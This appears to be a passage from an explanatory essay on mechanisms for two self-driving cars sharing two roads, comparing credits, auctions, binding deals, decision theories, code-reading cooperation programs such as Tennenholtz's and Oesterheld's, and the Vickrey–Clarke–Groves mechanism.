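Credits handle differences between one person's days better than lasting differences between people. Suppose the two passengers use Salazar and colleagues' scheme, and each trip on the autobahn uses one point of karma while each trip on the beachfront earns one. The first passenger takes the beachfront every day and piles up karma without ever spending it. The second takes the autobahn every day and runs out. The same rule that stops rich people from buying the fast road every day then forces this passenger off the autobahn, even though nobody else wanted to use it.

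A sealed auction in which the winner pays the loser's bid would avoid the problem. The first passenger would bid nothing for the autobahn, so the second would get it free on every trip.

### Deals between cars

If the cars can make binding deals, any payment between 1 and 3 points for the autobahn leaves both better off than the jam, but they still have to agree on the amount. With a payment of s, the car on the autobahn keeps 6 − s and the other gets 2 + s. If s is below 2, both want the autobahn, and if it is above 2, both would rather be paid to leave it. They can settle the amount by having one car name a payment and the other choose a road. The second car will choose the better deal, so the first does best to name 2, which leaves each car with 4.

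Both cars need confidence that the deal will hold. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes how two programs could build that confidence gradually, without either having to trust the other with everything at once. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. The programs take turns adding a line of code that makes them cooperate with a probability of 40%. If one doesn't add its next line, the other defects with a probability of 60%, so the first gets at most 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would get from full cooperation.

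### Two copies of the same program

Two cars of the same make may not need an agreement, because each can expect the other to decide as it does. That expectation was enough in Conitzer's example, where both cars needed to make the same choice and drive defensively.

Acting alike is less useful when the cars need different roads. Two copies that always make the same choice will either both take the autobahn or both take the beachfront. If they randomise separately, the best they can do is still 3.2 each, which they get when each takes the autobahn with 80% probability.

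Even that depends on how the cars reason. Under causal decision theory, the standard approach in economics, a car treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Against a car that takes the autobahn 80% of the time, the autobahn has an expected payoff of 3.6 and the beachfront 1.6, so the car takes the autobahn every time, and so does its copy. Under functional decision theory, a car takes into account that the same program is making both choices, so it takes the autobahn 80% of the time.

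Conitzer has reservations about functional decision theory. He imagines a perfect predictor that pays you $100 if it believes you would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone. Under the theory, you should cause the disaster even after learning that the predictor has decided not to pay, which he finds unacceptable. A carmaker can avoid this dispute by setting the probability to 0.8 itself.

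The program can do even better by using something that differs between the copies. If it compares serial numbers and sends the car with the lower one to the autobahn on even dates, the cars take different roads every time and average 4.

Cars from different makers could cooperate by reading each other's code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A version for the two cars would follow a shared coin toss if their code matches and take the autobahn if it doesn't. Both makers would want to install it, since two matching cars average 4 and a car with any other code gets at most 3.

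The rule is fragile, because one company's cars may no longer match each other after a trivial software update. Caspar Oesterheld's more robust program, from 2018, cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the other program would do against it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two such programs cooperate even if their code differs in other ways. On the two roads, cooperating means giving up the autobahn, so the cars would copy each other's yielding, both take the beachfront and score 0. A route-choice version would have to copy whether the other car respects the coin toss, not which road it takes.

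### What the passengers get out of it

All these arrangements can work using only the cars' scores, which don't distinguish between AB and BA. The table shows how that affects the passengers. The cars' averages don't include any charge.

| Arrangement | Where the cars go | Cars' average | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AA | 3 | 2.5 |
| Charge of 3, cars choose at random | Apart on 48% of trips | 3 | 3.06 |
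| Identical cars, choosing at random | Apart on 32% of trips | 3.2 | 2.94 |
| Enforced coin toss, or taking turns | AB and BA equally often | 4 | 4 |
| One car pays the other | AB or BA | 4 | 3 or 5 |
| BA every time | BA | 4 | 5 |

The identical cars score higher than the cars that pay a charge, but their passengers do slightly worse. Taking turns gives the first passenger an average of 3.5 and the second an average of 4.5, because half the trips still end in AB.

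A small change to the rota would fix this by letting a passenger give away a turn on the autobahn. Whenever the first passenger's turn comes up, giving it away raises that passenger's payoff from 3 to 4 and the second passenger's from 3 to 6. The result is BA on every trip, and nobody has to provide any information beyond a yes.

Prices can do the same if passengers choose for themselves, or if their cars weigh the price as they would. With any charge between 0 and 6 on the autobahn, the beachfront is better for the first passenger whichever road the second takes. The second then takes the empty autobahn, so BA is the only equilibrium. When the cars used their own scores, the same charge left their choices uncertain.

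A posted price also gives passengers little reason to misrepresent their preferences, because someone who picks a road other than the one they prefer gets a worse trip. They have more reason to do so if the company uses today's choice to set tomorrow's price for the same person. Bıyık and colleagues guard against this by requiring that everyone see the same menu, although they also suggest occasionally breaking that rule with personal promotions that help the company learn what a passenger wants.

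Bargaining gives passengers a much stronger reason to hide their preferences. The first passenger would take the beachfront without compensation, but could pretend to strongly prefer the autobahn and demand nearly 3 points to leave it, because the second passenger gains 3 when the jam clears. If the second refuses and the first keeps pretending, both end up in the jam.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is a payment rule that makes reporting payoffs honestly everyone's best strategy. A planner picks the outcome with the highest total reported payoff. Each passenger then pays the difference between the most the other could have got in any outcome and what the other gets in the chosen one. With the passengers' original payoffs, the planner picks BA and nobody pays, because BA is both passengers' favourite outcome.

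The payments that keep reports honest can be large when passengers want the same road. If both passengers valued trips as their cars do, the one who got the autobahn would pay 6 − 2 = 4 points. Both would then be left with 2, less than the 3 they get in the jam. They would be better off than in the jam only if they got the 4 points back in some form, and a refund that depended on their reports could tempt them to lie again.
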